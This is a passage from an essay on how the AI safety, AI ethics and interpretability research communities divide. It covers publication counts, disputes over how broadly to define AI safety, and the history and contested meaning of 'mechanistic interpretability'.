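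The safety and ethics communities differ more in what they accept as evidence. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. They counted 34 safety papers and 318 ethics papers in 2020. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213, although the number of ethics papers also grew, at about the same pace as the conferences. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three conferences devoted to ethics.

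| What the papers contain | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Any mention of harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

The last row partly reflects how Silva and Oduro defined harm to people, since they did not count catastrophic risk alone. This caveat applies less to the other rows. A reviewer from either field would find much of the other field's evidence unfamiliar.

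### How much the name should cover

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that AI safety already covered much more than the fear of extinction. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research up to November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found. They sorted these into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled training examples. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems and included the few papers directly about existential risk.

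The search terms help explain this result. A paper qualified for screening if it mentioned AI or machine learning along with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard word in research on noisy data. The review then kept only papers that gave the need for safe AI as part of their motivation, which removed many irrelevant ones. But it left out the forums and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appeared. It also ended before the steepest growth began in 2024.

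Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh give three reasons for a broad definition of AI safety. A narrow one may exclude people who work on safe AI but don't share the founders' fears, mislead the public into thinking safety is only about extinction, and make people who doubt those fears resist safety measures in general. A broad field could also borrow from aviation and other industries with long experience of preventing accidents. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't want researchers to stop studying existential risk.

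Supporters of a narrower definition can reply that a catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. Silva and Oduro, who oppose this view, quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying in 2023 that other issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct. Supporters can also argue that a funder who wants to prevent catastrophes needs to know how many people are working on this, and that a broad label hides the number. Even under the narrow definition that Silva and Oduro used, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risks. Much of that research appears outside conferences, but someone who heard only that safety papers had multiplied 38-fold might conclude that plenty of people were working on these subjects.

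Silva and Oduro object that a narrow definition determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Most companies' frameworks for handling dangerous AI don't require action when a model discriminates, although Nvidia's and Cohere's cover discrimination. Silva and Oduro attribute the omission to the AI safety movement's intellectual roots. Their counts can't test that explanation, because an ordinary division of labour between two fields would produce similar numbers. The missing rules matter more than the counts, because companies act on their frameworks.

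People on each side also question whether the other deserves resources. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that speculation about extinction diverts money and talent from helping people AI is harming now, and a "scoping argument" that calls for justice are too vague for engineers to act on. Both arguments are boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, but either could still be correct.

A broad definition of AI safety seems better for deciding who may attend a conference or learn from whom, but narrow categories are more useful for deciding where money should go. A funder can use them without telling anyone to stop calling their work AI safety.

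### The word "mechanistic"

Interpretability researchers have argued over the word "mechanistic". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The term can mean research that identifies cause and effect inside a model, any research on a model's internals, any work by the community that uses the name, or all interpretability research.

Suppose someone uses a linear probe to show that a model's activations contain information about grammar. This work is mechanistic under the first meaning only if they also show that the model uses the information. It is mechanistic under the second and fourth meanings, and under the third it depends on who did the experiment.

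Olah introduced the term in 2020 for research on image models, to distinguish that work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer and which many researchers had begun to distrust. The approach was new in computer vision. But when Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, specialists in natural language processing (NLP) had been examining the insides of such models since at least 2016. They had run a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and one of their main conferences had given the subject its own track in 2020.

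For two years the two communities had little contact. The mechanistic researchers shared most of their results on LessWrong and other forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, while the NLP researchers published at conferences. The language-model readings in popular beginners' guides often started with work from 2021 or 2022, so newcomers had little reason to suspect that earlier work existed.

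When mechanistic interpretability researchers started publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained that the new work reinvented old methods. One disputed method was activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper in his guide to the field that year, but two groups had used it on neural networks in 2020.

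Forgetting earlier precautions may have done more harm than misplacing credit. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. When researchers checked sparse autoencoders on random models in 2025, they found a similar problem. The earlier result was a good reason to run this check sooner, though it didn't settle whether sparse autoencoders had the same flaw.

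Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the NLP side, and much of their evidence for rediscovery consists of social media posts by annoyed colleagues. Nobody seems to have compared the two literatures systematically. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the mechanistic community with making the subject popular and with some new discoveries. For example, earlier work had mostly described components one at a time, but Anthropic's researchers explained how certain components work in pairs to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after ABABA.

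Many NLP researchers then began calling their own work mechanistic interpretability, since the name helped attract students and grants. Meanwhile, the mechanistic community took up methods closely related to the saliency maps that Olah had coined the term to exclude. Almost everyone in interpretability now worked under the name, and it had lost most of its meaning, much as one would expect from the trade-off between recruitment and identity.

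Since then, prominent members of the two communities have worked together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has coauthors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the safety organization Apollo Research, and Harvard, Northeastern and Tel Aviv universities. A shared list of open problems may help newcomers avoid repeating old work.

Others have tried to repair the definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose four conditions, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out. A mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a step-by-step chain of causes, and make predictions that could be false. The grammar probe would fail the third condition. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability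 Needs Philosophy*, want philosophers to help clarify the field's concepts, so they evidently consider the matter unsettled.

The 2025 survey *Unboxing the Black Box* concludes that the clash led to a productive dialogue but that academics have not widely adopted the term "mechanistic". This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the steep rise in preprints on mechanistic interpretability since 2021, unless most of the preprints' authors belong to a few communities. People will keep using the word loosely if doing so helps them get jobs, even if it is better defined.

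### What division costs and what it protects

Kuhn later came to see the splitting of specialties as a way for science to progress, because an isolated group can concentrate on a narrower set of problems. The history of interpretability partly supports this. Many NLP researchers who studied the insides of models had struggled to find an audience before they had their own workshop and conference track. The mechanistic community developed its approach largely on blogs and forums, where researchers didn't have to persuade conference reviewers that their questions were worth asking.

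New specialties can also give researchers in a crowded field more topics to study. Social history's share of American history dissertations rose from 6.8% in 1958 to 27.1% in 1978, while the number of history PhDs soared and then crashed. Kaiser suggests that departments with record numbers of students may have welcomed social history's almost limitless supply of new topics. He cautions that the timing alone doesn't prove this, and the social movements of the 1960s probably also contributed.

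It can be hard to tell whether separate conferences protect a topic or the rest of the field excludes it. Of the 254 papers on race that Silva and Oduro found, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers. Reviewers there may understand such work better, or reviewers elsewhere may reject it. Either way, researchers who attend only the main machine-learning conferences will miss most of it. Several of these papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to align a model, worked badly for speakers of African American English, which the people who build such filters most need to know.

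Separation does the most damage when two groups use similar methods on the same models, because each can waste months rediscovering what the other already knows. By 2023 this was true of the interpretability communities, and the mechanistic researchers no longer needed much protection. Safety and ethics researchers mostly ask different questions, so separate conferences do them less harm, except when one group's remedy causes a problem that the other studies.

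Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that test whether a model both resists attempts to get around its rules and treats different groups fairly. They also want joint conference tracks with reviewers from both AI safety and AI ethics. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI exists partly to bring these communities together, but they note that even its calls for papers tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Joint tracks would need reviewers who know both literatures, and experienced reviewers are already scarce. It would be easier to add a few older NLP papers to the guides that newcomers to interpretability read first.
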